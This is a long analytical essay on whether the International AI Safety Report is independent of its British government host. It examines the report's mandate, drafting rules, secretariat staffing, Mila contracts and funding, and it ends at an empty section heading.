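# The independence of the International AI Safety Report from the British government that hosts it

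## The Report, its British host and the change in British policy

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific review of general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks (the large language models behind chatbots are an example). It summarises existing research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks, but does not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to comment on the drafts.

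The British government commissioned the Report and houses most of its secretariat, the staff who administer it. Ministers changed Britain's AI policy considerably between the first full edition and the second. Readers therefore have some reason to ask whether the text reflects only the evidence or also the government's preferences.

### The Bletchley mandate

The Report goes back to the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, convened at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models carried particular safety risks, in part because nobody fully understood what the models could do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and put a shared scientific understanding of such risks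 first on their agenda. They already distinguished these risks from a broader set of problems, including bias, privacy and fairness, which they also acknowledged and welcomed work on in existing international forums.

Sunak claimed the idea of a report as his own. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) told delegates that he had proposed a global expert panel the week before, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. He said every country present had committed to nominate experts.

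Britain set out the terms in a statement it issued as chair on the summit's last day, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The countries agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI. Its scope would be narrow, and its authors would synthesise existing research instead of producing new material and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The statement does not define "independent".

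It does divide the work, though unevenly. The countries agreed to support the Report and supply advisers, while Britain, "as host", commissioned Bengio and undertook to set up the secretariat. Bengio also said that the UK government had appointed him, in *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. In a UK government press release of May 2024, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, recalled what she had made clear "when I commissioned Professor Bengio". Ministers later called the Report a product of more than 30 countries' mandate, and they were right about the mandate, but it was Britain that commissioned the Report.

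The arrangement was also meant to be short. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the "principles and procedures" for who decides what. It applied only to the two iterations of the first report and left the secretariat to explore options for anything after 2024. Britain stayed on by later agreement. In its press release for the first full edition, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK government said that Britain would keep providing the secretariat until a suitable long-term international home was agreed, and that Bengio would remain Chair "for 2025".

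### The editions

Five publications had come out of the mandate by February 2026.

- The interim report appeared on 17 May 2024, ahead of the Seoul summit. As described in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, it covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and the technical methods for reducing those risks.
- The 2025 edition appeared on 29 January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, presented it as the work of 96 experts. It covers the same ground at length, with risks that run from cyberattacks and loss of control to bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright.
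- The First Key Update followed in October 2025. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covered the gains from training models to reason step by step, and what those gains meant for biological risk, cyber security, jobs and human oversight.
- The Second Key Update came out in November 2025. There Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, turned to technical safeguards and to the ways companies and governments manage risk.
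- The 2026 edition appeared in February 2026, ahead of the India summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the three basic questions but confined the risks to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which makes the scope narrower than in 2025.

### Where the secretariat sits

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the ministry responsible for the Report when both full editions came out. The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under either name), was part of DSIT throughout that period. *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (MLex, 2026) reported that AISI's work would move to the Cabinet Office. AISI describes itself as a research organisation with over 100 technical staff and says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the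 risks of advanced AI. It tests models for dangers to national security and public safety and works on safeguards, so it produces evidence on many of the questions that the Report covers.

Most of the secretariat works at AISI. The contributors' page of the 2025 edition lists eight people at AISI and two at Mila; the 2026 edition lists nine and five. The British share of names has fallen from four fifths to just under two thirds, though counting names is a poor guide to how much each person did. The Crown owns both editions, and each opens with a foreword by a British minister. The enquiries address belongs to DSIT, and the 2025 edition is numbered DSIT 2025/001 in the ministry's research series.

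### The turn in British policy

The government that set all this up was Conservative, but Labour won the election of July 2024. Within days, ministers asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to write a plan for AI. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) was published on 13 January 2025, with 50 recommendations for growing the British AI sector, driving adoption across the economy and improving products and services. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, endorsed it the same day in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* as a unique chance to boost growth. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, described a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". That description is fair, but Clifford still counted global leadership on AI safety, through AISI, among the prerequisites without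 which the plan's ambition "would not be credible".

The next step came in February 2025, when Britain and the United States both refused to sign the closing declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to *International AI Safety Report published*, by the law firm Wiggin. The 2025 edition was supposed to inform discussion at the summit, and the declaration called for AI that was, among other things, inclusive, ethical and safe. Britain objected that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also cited national security and global governance in the House of Commons. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, found the motives unclear and said Britain appeared to have watered down its earlier stance.

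On 14 February, within days of the Paris summit, Kyle renamed the institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that its scientists would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control, and that they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The Report's host had thus begun to seek partnerships with companies whose products the Report assesses.

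The effect of the renaming is less clear than the headlines suggested. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better matched priorities the team had always had. On his account, AISI did not stop covering bias, because bias had never been central to its work. In a letter to Onwurah the same day, Kyle (2025) added that other parts of DSIT dealt with bias, through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance. Even if no project closed as a result, Kyle signalled his priorities to the institute's staff by publicly listing what it would not study.

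Ministers had promised legislation on frontier AI, and in January 2025 the law firm Hogan Lovells still expected a bill, limited in scope and aimed at advanced foundation models. Another law firm, BCLP (2025), noted that the government's response to Clifford's plan gave no further clarity about regulation. In February Onwurah complained that there was no sign of the bill, and the government had still not introduced one when the 2026 edition came out a year later. By then ministers were reviewing the plan's first year mainly in terms of AI adoption in hospitals, schools and small firms (UK government, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, "One Year On").

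The two editions can be compared because the 2025 edition was produced almost entirely before the change in British policy and the 2026 edition entirely after it. Writing for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, before Clifford's plan came out. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit and the Munich conference. The comparison is imperfect because Labour had already been in office for five months when writing for the 2025 edition ended.

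### The government's own case

Ministers did not accept that they had traded safety for growth. Kyle's argument in Munich was roughly that Britain would grow richer from AI only if businesses and the public used it, that they would use it only if they trusted it, and that they would trust it only if someone understood the dangers and reduced them. He therefore saw work on security as a condition of growth, not a drag on it, and added that AISI's testing was no barrier to market access. In Parliament he said that none of the promised prosperity was possible without mitigating the risks. Ministers made a similar argument in their forewords to the Report. Kyle and his French counterpart Clara Chappaz wrote in 2025 that there would be no adoption without safety, and Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI in 2026, wrote that a shared understanding of capabilities would "build trust, enable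 adoption" and bring prosperity.

The second step of Kyle's argument is weak. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, at a time when most risk management remained voluntary. Many people evidently adopt the technology without waiting for assurance. Kyle could answer that he was talking about businesses, which have more to lose, or that one serious disaster would change the public's mind. Both answers seem reasonable. But the argument also gives no reason to prefer security to fairness, because a bank would lose trust in a lending model that discriminates just as it would in one that leaks data. Kyle needed a separate reason for leaving bias out of AISI's remit, and he said that other officials were responsible for it.

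Pressure from a growth-minded British government would be more likely to change which risks the Report stresses than to make it play down risk overall. Kyle cited the 2025 edition approvingly in his speech, his statement and his letter, each time for its warning that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. A host with his views would want the Report to say plenty about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, less about bias, something favourable about adoption, and nothing that reads like a demand for the missing bill. The 2026 edition did drop bias as a separate subject, so the possibility of British influence deserves serious attention, although the narrow mandate of 2023 would have allowed the same choice before Labour had an AI policy.

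### What independence from a host means

Here, a report counts as independent of its host to the extent that, given the same evidence, its text would have been the same if the host had wanted something different.

The Report's independence depends on whether its text changes because the host wanted it to. If a British official points out a wrong figure in a draft and the writers correct it, the host has changed the text, but only by supplying a fact that would have persuaded the writers whoever raised it. If the official asks for a gentler sentence because a minister is about to give a speech, and the writers agree, the host's wishes have shaped the text. The government's own account of the 2025 edition does not separate these two cases. On the page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), officials wrote that there had been "no industry or government influence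 over the content", then immediately praised the valuable input of industry leaders during review. Both claims can be true only if "influence" means pressure and excludes argument.

Independence from the host is different from editorial independence and from balance. Editorial independence is the authors' power to decide scope and wording without anyone else's consent, which anyone can check by reading the rules. Independence from the host cannot be checked this way because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Balance is the fair representation of the range of expert views, and a report can lack it even if no government has ever put pressure on its authors.

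A host has at least five channels through which its wishes could reach the text.

1. Editorial control. The host demands a change, or has a veto. This is the most direct channel and probably the riskiest for the host, because the authors know about it and can go public. Under the 2024 principles the Chair has the final say.
2. Money. The host pays, and could stop paying. It need never make a threat, since people who depend on a grant can work out for themselves what might endanger it.
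3. Staff. The host employs the people who organise the work. According to the 2024 principles, the secretariat gathers the advisory panel's comments, coordinates the edits that follow and advises the Chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience. None of that is a power to decide, but whoever summarises a hundred comments for a busy Chair has some effect on which of them he remembers.
4. The setting of scope. A subject that falls outside the report cannot embarrass anyone. The governments at Bletchley used this channel in the open when they limited the Report to frontier AI and ruled out recommendations. The second limit is convenient for a host with a stalled bill, since the authors may not urge Parliament to pass it. It also protects the authors, who would otherwise have to take sides in the domestic quarrels of some 30 countries.
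5. The choice of people. A host that picks a chair whose views it already knows may have no need to say anything afterwards. Britain picked Bengio. He picks the writers, with advice from the secretariat.

One channel of influence can replace another, so a guarantee that closes one proves little about the rest. Some are also harder to detect, since a writer who drops an awkward paragraph before showing it to anyone leaves no trace, whereas a veto produces emails and angry authors.

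Actual British influence on the Report and the appearance of it can each occur without the other. The Crown ownership, the minister's foreword and the DSIT address give a sceptical reader in Beijing or Brasília grounds for suspicion, but none of them changes the science. The dropped paragraph does change the science, without giving readers any reason to suspect it. The appearance of influence is therefore at most very weak evidence of actual influence. It is still harmful, because the Report is meant to give governments a shared understanding, and a government that thinks it is a British document will discount it even if every sentence is the authors' own.

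A host could pay for everything and have no say over the text. The authors would then have complete editorial independence under the rules, but whether they were independent of the host would depend on other facts, above all when the money arrives. If the host provided ten years' funding at the outset and could not take it back, the authors would be independent, however bad the arrangement looked, because they could write what they liked about the host's policies without risking their funding. If the host decided each year whether to pay for another edition, the authors would have a reason to keep it content, and they might adjust the text to suit it even if it had never asked for a change.

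The definition allows for degrees of independence. An all-or-nothing test would be too strict, because most research runs on grants that someone can decline to renew, and it would be odd to conclude that hardly any scientist is independent. Renewable money matters more when the people writing the Report need it, when the host could plausibly withdraw, and when no other funder is ready to replace it. A professor with a university post who drafts a few pages loses little if the Report ends, while a full-time member of the team loses a job. The host's threat to leave is also weaker if leaving would be embarrassing in front of 30 other governments. A host with no say over the text may still have a large say over who writes the Report, who staffs it and what it is about, so the host in the hard case might have four channels of influence open and only the first one closed.

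The Report resembles the second version of the case more than the first. In January 2025 Britain pledged to provide a secretariat for as long as the search for another host lasted, but confirmed the Chair for one year.

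## Who decides what the Report says

Formally, the British government has no say over the Report's wording. The principles it published in February 2024 are fairly clear that the Chair makes the final decision, but much less clear about what happens before then.

### The Chair's final say

Paragraph 17 gives the Chair "final decision-making authority" over the scope of the Report, the membership of the writing team and the content, including the final wording. The Expert Advisory Panel advises him, and its members may put a disagreement on record, but the decision is his. Ministers have no role in the procedure. If an official at DSIT had insisted on deleting a paragraph from the 2025 edition, Bengio, as Chair, could have refused and cited a published rule.

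In his foreword to the 2025 edition, published under a Labour government, Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that the British government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. He had used the same sentence in the interim report, when the Conservatives were in office.

The principles, including paragraph 17, do not cover who appoints the Chair, who could replace him, or who decides when an edition comes out. They set the second publication for the last quarter of 2024, but it appeared on 29 January 2025. The delay was short and probably innocent, since the edition still came out before the February summit it was meant to inform. But a host that controlled the date could hold back an awkward edition until after a vote in Parliament without changing its text.

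The principles also provide no means of enforcement. They are not a statute, and they create no body to which the Chair could complain. If the host overruled him, he could resign or object in public. That is a serious threat from Bengio, because he is one of the best-known scientists in the field and the host would have to explain his departure to some 30 other governments. A less eminent chair would have the same authority under paragraph 17 but would be much less able to defend it.

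### Neutrality and confidentiality

Besides the ban on policy recommendations, paragraph 11 requires reports to be "neutral on policy issues". The ban is easy to apply, but neutrality is harder because many scientific findings help one side of a political dispute. Suppose researchers found that companies test their models less thoroughly where no law requires testing. Campaigners for such a law would quote this finding about company behaviour, and an official could object, in good faith or not, that including it was not neutral. The principles include no test for telling a finding with political consequences from a political statement, so the Chair has to judge each case himself.

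Under paragraph 3, the process of producing reports should be "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality and security classification. This exception applies to the process, so it does not by itself allow a government to censor the contents. It is still broad, since the principles do not identify who decides that something is confidential, and the Chair's listed powers do not include overruling that person. The issue could easily come up at AISI, whose staff test models for dangers to national security. If they told the Chair that a draft passage on biological weapons came too close to something sensitive, the conversation could stay secret without anyone breaking a rule.

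### What the secretariat does

Paragraphs 26 to 30 set out the secretariat's duties. It oversees "all administrative tasks" and makes sure that the Report is good and on time. Which government employs the staff matters mainly because the secretariat also takes part in the edits, works with governments to form the Panel, and advises the Chair on who should write. Under paragraph 29, it should also advise the Chair "in all their duties". Those duties include settling the scope and the wording, so the British officials in the secretariat may advise on both.

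Most of this help is probably ordinary support. Somebody has to reconcile the comments of dozens of people, and Bengio wrote on his website that the secretariat for the interim report was "incredibly well organized, agile and thoughtful". There is no reason to doubt him. But a Chair who trusts his staff will more often accept their suggested wording without asking where it came from, which makes the secretariat's advice more influential.

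AISI described itself as having a larger role in the Report than the principles gave it. The week after the interim report came out, AISI presented it as the third of its own products, and on a separate web page the UK government called it "coordinated by AISI". Public bodies like to claim credit, so these descriptions don't prove who wrote what. But they suggest that people at AISI saw the Report as partly their own work, and people who see a report that way tend to have opinions about what it should say.

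AISI organised the review of the interim report and also commented on it. In the acknowledgements, which the UK government published with the report, the secretariat thanked AISI and four other British organisations for support, comments and feedback. The same edition listed its British staff only as a "UK Government Secretariat", without names.

Later editions improve on this by naming every member of the secretariat. Of the nine secretariat members at AISI in 2026, only three were on the 2025 list, whereas both of Mila's earlier staff stayed on. The Mila staff are not British civil servants, but they do receive British funding. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice, explains that AISI needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the people who would deliver the Report.

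### Rules for the first report only

Paragraph 14 of the principles calls for a review and an update before any further reports, and paragraph 15 limits what comes "below" it to the first report. Neutrality and openness come above paragraph 15, while the Chair's final say, the secretariat's duties and the Panel's role come below it. Read literally, the principles ban policy recommendations indefinitely but give the Chair authority over the wording only for the first report, the 2025 edition. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this, and presumably expected somebody to carry out the review.

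No revised version of the principles seems to be public. In October 2025, the government's web page for the principles and the Panel that advises Bengio still described the 2024 document, in the present tense, as an account of how the Report would work. The same page also announced a second publication. Officials had updated the page once, in July 2025, to change the list of Panel members, but did not use that update to post new rules.

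The government stated on its page for the 2025 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, that the work followed the principles, which the Chair and the Panel had agreed. The 2026 edition's account of its process does not mention them. A revised version of the principles may exist in private, or the contract with Mila may contain editorial terms. Most likely, everyone carried on as before, with Bengio deciding what the Report said. If so, his authority as Chair over the 2026 edition rested on habit and his standing, and he could not have cited a published rule that was clearly in force if the government had overruled him.

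It is also unclear who would have to consent to new rules. The government announced the first set and the Panel's members on the same day, so if the Panel agreed to those rules, it did so either before the public knew who its members were or after the rules were published. The UK government's press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* describes the principles as "inspired by best practice" at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but does not identify who drafted them.

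### Drafting and review in 2026

Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the 2025 edition, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead, advised Bengio during planning for the 2026 edition, which ran from February to July 2025. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists both men as interim leads for 2026. Two lead writers and three chapter leads then headed a writing team of 33.

According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists next read early drafts of the parts they know about. The team then sends a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers acting as advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The acknowledgements list about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Finally, the writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair consider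 the feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate".

This account does not mention the secretariat. According to the government, the secretariat organised the review in 2025. It may have handed the job to others for 2026, but more probably the team did not think its part worth mentioning. The introduction also refers to feedback from reviewers in government, but the acknowledgements do not list them. Readers cannot tell whether these reviewers were only Panel members, some of whom work for governments, or also included officials at AISI, as they would have for the interim report.

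The 2026 edition's main claim to independence is that its authors had "full discretion" over the content, a phrase also used in the two earlier editions. The edition gives different accounts of who held this discretion. The opening description gives it to the writing team, a group of just over 30 people led by the Chair. In the introduction, however, Bengio and colleagues count more than 100 experts as the writing team, including the Panel. The abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) mentions the Panel and then over 100 contributors, and attributes full discretion to "these independent experts". Read literally, the abstract would give people nominated by governments a share in the control of the text, whereas the 2024 principles give one man the final say.

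Loose drafting is probably why the statement doesn't make clear who was free from influence, but the ambiguity makes the claim hard to assess. The claim also comes from the people whose independence is in question. It is still some evidence, because more than 30 writers put their names to the edition, and any of them whom an official had overruled could contradict it in public. It is weaker evidence about the influence of advice, because a writer with full discretion could accept every change the secretariat proposed and still sign the statement honestly.

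### The disclaimer, Crown ownership and the website

Each edition carries a disclaimer. According to the 2025 version, the Report "does not represent" the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. By the Second Key Update of November 2025, the wording had changed to "does not necessarily represent", which the 2026 edition keeps. The change is sensible, since Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text and presumably agrees with some of it. The disclaimer protects Britain and the other governments from having the Report's claims attributed to them. It is not evidence that they stayed out of the drafting, because a text that officials had entirely rewritten could carry the same disclaimer.

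The Crown owns the copyright in the Report, but this is less alarming than it looks. Under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, Crown copyright arises when an officer or servant of the Crown makes a work in the course of his duties. The National Archives' *Crown copyright* distinguishes this from Crown-owned copyright, which covers works that the government commissioned from others and acquired the rights to by contract. The interim report was labelled "Crown copyright", as if civil servants had written it. The 2025 and 2026 editions are labelled "Crown owned", which suits a work commissioned from outside scientists much better.

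In either case the government publishes the text under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and republish it with an acknowledgement. If DSIT took down an edition that a minister disliked, a university could lawfully republish it. Ownership therefore gives the host very little power over a published edition, although the licence does not protect drafts.

The UK government classed the interim report on GOV.UK, its official website, as "Research and analysis", a heading it also uses for ministries' own work. It classed the 2025 edition as an "Independent report", but later withdrew that edition's page and directed readers to a separate website for the Report, where updates and future editions would appear. The separate website makes the Report look less like a ministry paper, but it would make the Report more independent only if somebody outside the ministry controlled what was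 posted and removed.

Other links to the ministry, such as the series number and the enquiries address, stayed in place. In 2025 readers with questions about the content could also write to the scientific lead, who worked at Mila. The 2026 edition gives only the DSIT address, so the arrangement has become more British on this small point. The move may also make changes harder for outsiders to track, because GOV.UK pages carry a dated list of changes and a separate website doesn't have to. Outsiders can see from the GOV.UK list that officials revised the Panel list in July 2025 and left the principles unchanged.

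### A softened sentence

To see how the rules would work, suppose a draft of the 2026 edition contained the sentence "Voluntary commitments have not led companies to test their models adequately". A member of the secretariat at AISI, thinking of the government's stalled bill on frontier AI, suggests replacing it with "Evidence on whether voluntary commitments improve testing remains limited".

She is entitled to ask. If the 2024 principles still apply, advising on suitability for a policy audience is one of her duties, and she can add that the original sentence fits poorly with the rule on neutrality. She need not mention the bill. She may be acting on her own because she expects the sentence to annoy senior officials, or one of them may have asked her to intervene. The principles give that official no role, but they do not forbid him to talk to his own staff or require her to tell the Chair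 that he did. Britain's nominee on the Panel could also make the same point in the review, and the secretariat would collate that comment with the rest.

Bengio has the authority to decide what the Report says, but some changes to its wording may never come to him for a decision. The 2026 edition runs to roughly 150 pages before its references, and under the process it describes, chapter leads and lead writers also consider feedback and decide what to use. A chapter lead with several hundred comments to get through might well accept a milder sentence that is easy to defend. Bengio would then approve a final text that already contained the milder sentence, without having chosen between the two versions.

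If the suggestion does reach him, he might refuse it. He might also accept it, either because the evidence is thin and the first version claimed too much, or because the sentence does not seem worth a quarrel with the people who run his office. The published text would be the same whichever reason he had for accepting, but only in the second case would the host's wishes have changed the Report.

The public would see the final sentence, the names of the secretariat's staff and the statement about full discretion, but not the earlier draft, the suggestion or the reply. A Panel member who lost an argument could ask for a note of dissent, at least under the 2024 procedure, but the principles contain nothing similar for a writer who thought the original sentence was right. A journalist could ask DSIT for the emails under the Freedom of Information Act, but she would first have to suspect a problem,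 and the Act allows ministries to withhold some internal advice.

The rules give good protection against an order. A minister who wanted a paragraph removed would have to get past a Chair with published authority and an international reputation. The rules give almost no protection against a suggestion, which is what a sensible official would use. This does not show that British officials have softened anything, but the published record would look much the same if they had, so the absence of any known case of interference is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears.

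The IPCC, which the British government named as an inspiration for the principles, deals with part of this problem by publishing its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished. If a similar log for the International AI Safety Report covered the secretariat's suggestions as well as the outside reviewers' comments, it would show who asked for the milder sentence and what reason they gave, though not their motives.

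## Who pays for the Report

The British government pays Mila, and Mila pays people to write the Report. So when a member of AISI's staff proposes a milder sentence, her ministry may well be paying the person who reads the proposal as well as her, which would give her more influence.

In its 2024 principles, the UK government asked for transparency about "the interests of those contributing to outputs", but set no rule on who should fund the Report or pay its writers. Most of what outsiders can learn about the money comes from the contract award notices that DSIT publishes.

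### The contracts with Mila

In the earliest of these notices, dated 16 August 2024, the UK government announced a £200,000 contract with Mila for the first full report and an interim publication. DSIT made a direct award, meaning it invited no competing bids. It said that only Mila could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", which it did not explain. The notice has no end date. Officials seem to have filled it in rather carelessly, since they named price as the criterion for choosing a supplier when Mila was the only bidder.

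Oddly, DSIT and Mila signed the contract three months after the interim report came out. Perhaps DSIT paid for that report under an earlier arrangement, or perhaps Mila did the work first and signed later. In the second case, Mila would have finished the report before DSIT had agreed to pay for it, and so would have had a reason to avoid disputes with DSIT over the wording.

On 23 April 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology gave notice of a larger contract, under which it intended to pay Mila £720,000 to deliver the 2025/2026 Report, with work running from mid-May to 31 March 2026. On 19 May the department confirmed the supplier and the sum and moved the start to 3 June. The new contract was worth 3.6 times the old one, but this may overstate the growth in funding, because outsiders cannot tell how much of the earlier work the £200,000 covered. Planning for the 2026 edition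 had begun in February, so either the old contract was still running or some work was again done before its funding began.

This too was a direct award. Officials justified it on the legal grounds that only one supplier was technically able to do the work and that the contract extended or partly replaced an earlier one. In their fuller explanation, they argued mainly that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as Chair, and that hiring them through "Yoshua's organisation" would create a direct link that "cannot be achieved through a different organisation". They added that Mila had the expertise to find and recruit the right specialists.

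The point about accountability is reasonable and favours independence, because writers hired through an ordinary staffing agency might have looked to DSIT for instructions. But "cannot" is too strong, because a university could have employed the writers under a contract that made them answerable to the Chair. The notice also records that officials prepared an assessment of conflicts of interest, but does not give its contents. They presumably took into account that the Chair chooses the writers and founded the institute that receives the money.

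According to the April notice, Bengio holds a direct ministerial appointment, and the Secretary of State had agreed to extend it by 12 months. The Secretary of State, whose department pays the writers, therefore also decides whether Bengio stays on as Chair.

### What the sums cover and leave out

The 2025/2026 contract covers designers, language reviewers, proofreaders and a copyeditor as well as the writers. Because Mila does the hiring, no British official can promote or discipline the writers, but any money they earn under the contract comes from the British government.

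The 33 members of the writing team can't all be living on the £720,000. Shared equally, it would come to about £22,000 each, with nothing left for the designers and proofreaders. A few people with full-time jobs on the Report probably receive most of it, while professors and researchers with other employers get a modest fee or nothing. This is a guess, because the notices contain no breakdown, but it matters to the argument about dependence below.

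It is unclear whether Britain pays Bengio himself. In December 2025 a member of Parliament asked DSIT for the pay, hours and end date of each of its direct ministerial appointees. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, the minister Murray (2025) replied that Bengio's role takes 26 days a year and runs from 29 January 2025 to 31 March 2026. Murray said his list included pay, but it gives no figure for anyone. The omission does not suggest that Bengio works for free, because the list also leaves out the pay of a full-time executive chair at another office, who presumably has a salary.

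Future announcements may be more informative. Nick Thomas-Symonds, a Cabinet Office minister, pointed to October 2025 guidance on what ministries should disclose about such posts, including hours and end dates (Thomas-Symonds (2025), in *Public Appointments*). According to Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Public Appointments*, newly published guidance by March 2026 also referred to any pay, but he left publication to each ministry.

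The 26 days amount to one day a fortnight for all the Chair's duties, including approving about 150 pages of text. Bengio may well work far more than that. If he does not, he must rely heavily on the full-time staff, and the secretariat's suggestions matter more than his formal authority implies.

The £720,000 also leaves out a good deal of the cost. DSIT (2025) bought translation of the 2025/2026 Report separately, from Acolad UK, for £62,820. The largest omission is probably the time of AISI's staff. Even if most of the nine in the secretariat worked on the 2026 edition part-time, their salaries could easily add several hundred thousand pounds. When Kyle (2025) sent the 2025 edition to Onwurah's committee, he mentioned the secretariat's operational support but did not give its cost.

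Contract values don't show what DSIT actually paid. Any large payments to Mila should appear in DSIT's monthly lists of *departmental spending over £25,000*.

Neither the notices nor Kyle's letter names any other funder. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) credits the support of DSIT. There could still be a second source of money, such as Mila itself, and only Mila's accounts would settle the matter. Other institutions in effect donate staff time, because most Panel members and outside reviewers have employers elsewhere.

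### The argument from dependence

A sceptic could make the following argument from these facts.

1. The Report has a single funder, the British government.
2. The money comes in short contracts.
3. The funder is free not to renew them.
4. The people who produce the Report want it to continue.
5. So they have an incentive to please the funder, including in what they write.

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only an incentive to flatter whoever pays, and many people with that incentive don't act on it. The incentive is still worth knowing about because the drafts and the comments on them are private.

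On present evidence, Britain is probably the Report's only funder, at least for cash. That need not be permanent, because the sum is small for governments. Thirty countries could replace the £720,000 by paying £24,000 each. But the people working on the Report can't count on money that no one has promised, and as long as Britain alone pays, they have reason to care about its opinion.

The contracts are short, and their timing makes this worse. The 2026 edition came out on 3 February 2026, eight weeks before the contract with Mila and Bengio's term were both due to end, so the British government could read the finished text before committing to another edition. It had the same opportunity the year before, when it awarded the £720,000 contract almost four months after the 2025 edition came out.

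The UK government is only partly free not to renew its funding. It has promised to provide a secretariat until the Report has another home, and breaking that promise would be embarrassing. However, the promise does not cover the writers' pay or the size of the budget, so ministers could keep the promise and still halve the contract with Mila.

DSIT also weakened its own bargaining position when it justified the direct award by telling the public that no other organisation could do the job. It cannot now easily threaten to move the work from Mila to a more obliging organisation. But its case for Mila rests largely on Bengio being Chair, and ministers choose the Chair. They could replace both Bengio and Mila, or let the Report lapse. Either step would be drastic and very public, so an official would be unlikely to threaten it over a single sentence.

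Britain has renewed its funding. The larger contract came three months after Kyle's speech in Munich, so the turn toward growth and security did not lead ministers to underfund the Report. This is some evidence that the government is not hostile to the Report. It is weaker evidence that the authors were free to displease the government, because Kyle had liked the 2025 edition enough to cite it repeatedly. A better test would be a renewal decision made after an edition that embarrassed the government.

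The funding arrangements after March 2026 are less clear. On 17 March a government whip in the Lords, Lloyd of Effra (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described Britain in the present tense as the Report's secretariat, but did not mention a new contract or a further term for the Chair. DSIT, the contracting ministry, has since ceased to exist. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported that its responsibilities would pass to a department for business, innovation, science and trade. By September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan, addressed him as a minister in both that department and the Cabinet Office. Anyone seeking another contract may now have to persuade different officials, some of whom work mainly on business growth.

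DSIT could have more direct financial influence over the current edition than over the next one. Customers often withhold payment for services until they have accepted the work. If the contract lets DSIT do this with the Report's text, it could in principle refuse to pay for a draft it dislikes, regardless of the 2024 principles on final wording. It could not do so if it must pay for whatever the Chair approves. The notices give only the contract's value, dates and purpose, so they don't show which terms apply.

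### Who would lose if the money stopped

The remaining premise is that the people involved want the Report to continue, and the replies to the sceptic are strongest here. One reply is that Mila is a separate institution in Montreal and British ministers do not run it. Losing £720,000 would probably not endanger an institute that DSIT described as having the largest concentration of academic deep learning researchers, so Mila has little need to flatter its customer. This reply is much weaker for anyone Mila hires full-time with the money, unless it has other work for them when the contract ends.

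The other reply is that Bengio does not need the work. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) lists him as holding posts at the Université de Montréal and the research organisation LawZero, and as an adviser to Mila. According to Mila, he also co-chaired the first report of a UN scientific panel on AI, published in July 2026. He could live without whatever Britain pays him for 26 days a year. His reputation would probably survive a public row with a British minister, and might even improve.

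Bengio's independent income is a good answer to the charge that he might make concessions for money, but it would not stop him from making them to protect the Report. A Chair who believes that governments badly need a shared account of AI's dangers could reasonably decide that one paragraph is not worth risking the next edition over, and the more he cares about the work, the more tempting that concession becomes.

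The chapter leads may have more at stake financially than Bengio. If their salaries depend on the contract, some of the people who decide which comments to accept are relying on a contract whose end date they know, without his fame or other income.

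## What the advising governments can and cannot do

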